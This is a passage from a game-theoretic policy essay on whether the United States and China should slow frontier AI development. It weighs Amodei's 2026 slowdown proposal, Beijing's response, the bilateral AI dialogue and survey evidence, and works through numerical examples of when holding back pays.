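In September 2026 the head of a leading AI company argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that AI companies must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Progress "will still seem fast", he wrote. He had previously thought that building carefully and investing in safety might be enough, but said the drastic speed of advances since about that summer helped change his mind.

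In the essay, Amodei also asks Washington to keep powerful chips and chipmaking equipment from China and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese firms' remote use of data centres abroad, as Stan (2026) reports in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*. In the terms used here, Amodei thinks both c and g are large. The slowdown is his response to c, and the chip controls, which are meant to stop China from using the pause to catch up, are his response to g.

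Beijing may see the two halves of the plan as a single policy, because slower progress at the front is a concession by the United States but tighter controls would slow China by more. Beijing responded within two days. Stan attributes the response to the commerce ministry, while The News International's *China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (2026) attributes it to the Foreign Ministry and describes it as an accusation of fearmongering. Anyone using the response to estimate what Beijing believes might at least want to establish which ministry gave it.

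The reply is weak evidence about China's payoffs, because a Chinese government with stag hunt payoffs would object to a plan that asked Washington to restrict China's access to chips, and so would one determined to race. It is better evidence about second-order beliefs. Beijing treated the essay as Cold War politics, which suggests that it sees American talk of danger as a cover for containment, or wants others to see it that way. If Chinese officials think this, an American offer to slow down will reassure them less than Washington expects.

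American critics attacked Amodei's essay from both sides. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, agrees with Trump that winning is what counts. An argument of this kind needs a low p, since a slowdown is a gift only if China doesn't slow down too. Bauschard finds a contradiction in the essay and asks why, if AI is becoming hard for anyone to control, Americans should assume they would control the overwhelming advantage Amodei wants them to have. Bauschard also asks how China would react to such an advantage. Being unable to control it would lower the American payoff from winning, while frightening China would lower p by making China less likely to hold back.

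The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) collects its experts' assessments of commitments by the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies. But China's p concerns what the United States will do as a country. Company leaders who want to slow down make American restraint more likely, but they can't commit the president. Rendall and colleagues note that he played down the calls for a slowdown within days.

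### What the talks reveal

The two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start a new round of talks on AI safety, according to Chow's *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (2026). They discussed AI again in September's trade consultations, which China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described as candid, in-depth and constructive.

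Later that month, Xi Jinping visited Washington and the two sides announced a standing dialogue. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported the White House version, which uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's new name for AI. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the news site ChinaTechNews.com, quotes both governments' accounts, which match closely. Both governments said they would use the dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits, and would set up a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House expected the next exchange "by" November, and China's State Council expected it "in" November. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) reported that Beijing then called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI.

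An agreement to hold talks should raise p only slightly, because a government loses little by talking, whether or not it is willing to hold back. Suppose Washington gives a 30% chance that Beijing is willing. If a willing Beijing would agree to talks 95% of the time and an unwilling one 90% of the time, the agreement raises Washington's estimate to 31%. An offer to open China's largest data centres to inspectors would be stronger evidence. If a willing Beijing would make that offer half the time and an unwilling one only 5% of the time, the offer would raise the estimate from 30% to 81%. These percentages are invented, but the contrast does not depend on their exact values.

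Talking can even be useful to a state that plans to race. The former American officials in Chow's article recommend the talks because they offer Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials presumably see the same benefit. If China is eager to meet, Washington learns that it wants information, which it would want in any of the five games.

The incident channel could do more for second-order beliefs than for p. If an American AI agent broke into a Chinese network by accident, Beijing might take it for an attack, and Washington might not know how Beijing took it. Acemoglu and Wolitzky call these problems misperception and misunderstanding. A working channel would let each side explain what happened and find out how the other interpreted it. This would help even if neither side wanted a slower race.

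Several organisations have proposed joint work that could reveal more about the two governments' beliefs than talks alone. *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier*, from the Center for American Progress, proposed that the governments define urgent safety concerns and share AI research. The Institute for Progress (IFP), in Washington, recommends that they jointly write guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and prepare ways to verify them. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covered a similar discussion at the Brookings Institution, so Chinese state media have at least reported such ideas. Work on verification would be better evidence than another meeting, because a government that means to cheat has more to lose from it.

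### Surveys and forecasts

Surveys of AI experts are mostly about how large the danger is. Rendall and colleagues report that in the 2023 survey of AI researchers that several of the models use, 40% thought power-seeking AI had at least an even chance of emerging by 2043. That is relevant to c if leaders believe it, but the survey included no question about whether Washington or Beijing would hold back.

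In July 2026, by IFP's count, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. This shows that many people close to the technology see a danger worth slowing down for and do not think their employers should face it alone, as a player in a stag hunt might say. But people who sign open letters are not a random sample, and the signatories were appealing to the government because they could not make its decisions themselves.

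Surveys of the public can help estimate payoffs, because they can show whether voters would punish a president for racing or for losing. They are less useful for estimating what governments believe, because the respondents don't make the decision. A Chinese respondent's opinion of American intentions, for example, would be only indirect evidence of what Beijing thinks.

A forecast of whether the two countries will sign a treaty gives only a minimum for p, because a treaty requires Washington to be willing and the negotiators to succeed, as well as Beijing to be willing. Suppose forecasters put the chance of a treaty at 10%. That is the result if Washington is 40% likely to be willing, Beijing is 50% likely, and talks between two willing governments succeed half the time. But p could also be much higher with the same forecast. If Washington were only 20% likely to be willing and talks still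 succeeded half the time, the chance of a treaty would be 10% even if Beijing were certain to be willing.

Even that minimum concerns willingness to sign an agreement, and a state can sign one and break it, or hold back without signing anything. The forecast also reflects what the forecasters believe. The president's own estimate drives American policy, and it may be far from theirs.

### How much would a better estimate settle?

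None of this evidence supports a precise p. Suppose that a careful reader ended up with a range from 20% to 60% for Chinese restraint, in the sense of a slower pace. The reader would have to compare it with the threshold g/c, which is at least as uncertain. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that speed raises a country's chance of winning from 50% to 75%. The confidence needed to hold back then depends on how much risk racing adds and on how much worse a disaster is than finishing second:

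| Risk that racing adds | Disaster 3 times as bad | 10 times as bad | 30 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Racing is dominant | Racing is dominant | 83% |
| 5 points | Racing is dominant | 50% | 17% |
| 10 points | 83% | 25% | 8% |

Every cell matches a view that some serious people hold. In five of the nine, a country should race for any p between 20% and 60%, and in two it should hold back throughout that range. The answer depends on where p lies in the range only in the other two cells, whose thresholds are 50% and 25%. The cells are not equally likely, and a different range for p would change the count. Still, g/c varies a hundredfold across the table, from 8.3 to 0.083, while p varies threefold.

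This affects what a government should try to find out, because learning c can be worth more than learning p. Suppose that g is 2, c is 4, and p is equally likely to be 20% or 60%. On average p is 40%, below the threshold of one half, so the government races. If spies discovered the true p, the government would cooperate instead half the time and gain 0.4 when it did, so the discovery is worth 0.2. Suppose instead that p is known to be 40% and c is equally likely to be 1 or 8. Without more information, the government again races. If it discovered the true c, it would cooperate half the time and gain 1.2 when it did, so this discovery is worth 0.6, three times as much.

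Better evidence about the danger could also raise p itself if both governments accepted it. If Beijing saw more danger, it would need less confidence in American restraint to hold back, so Washington could expect more restraint from China without learning anything new about Chinese intentions.
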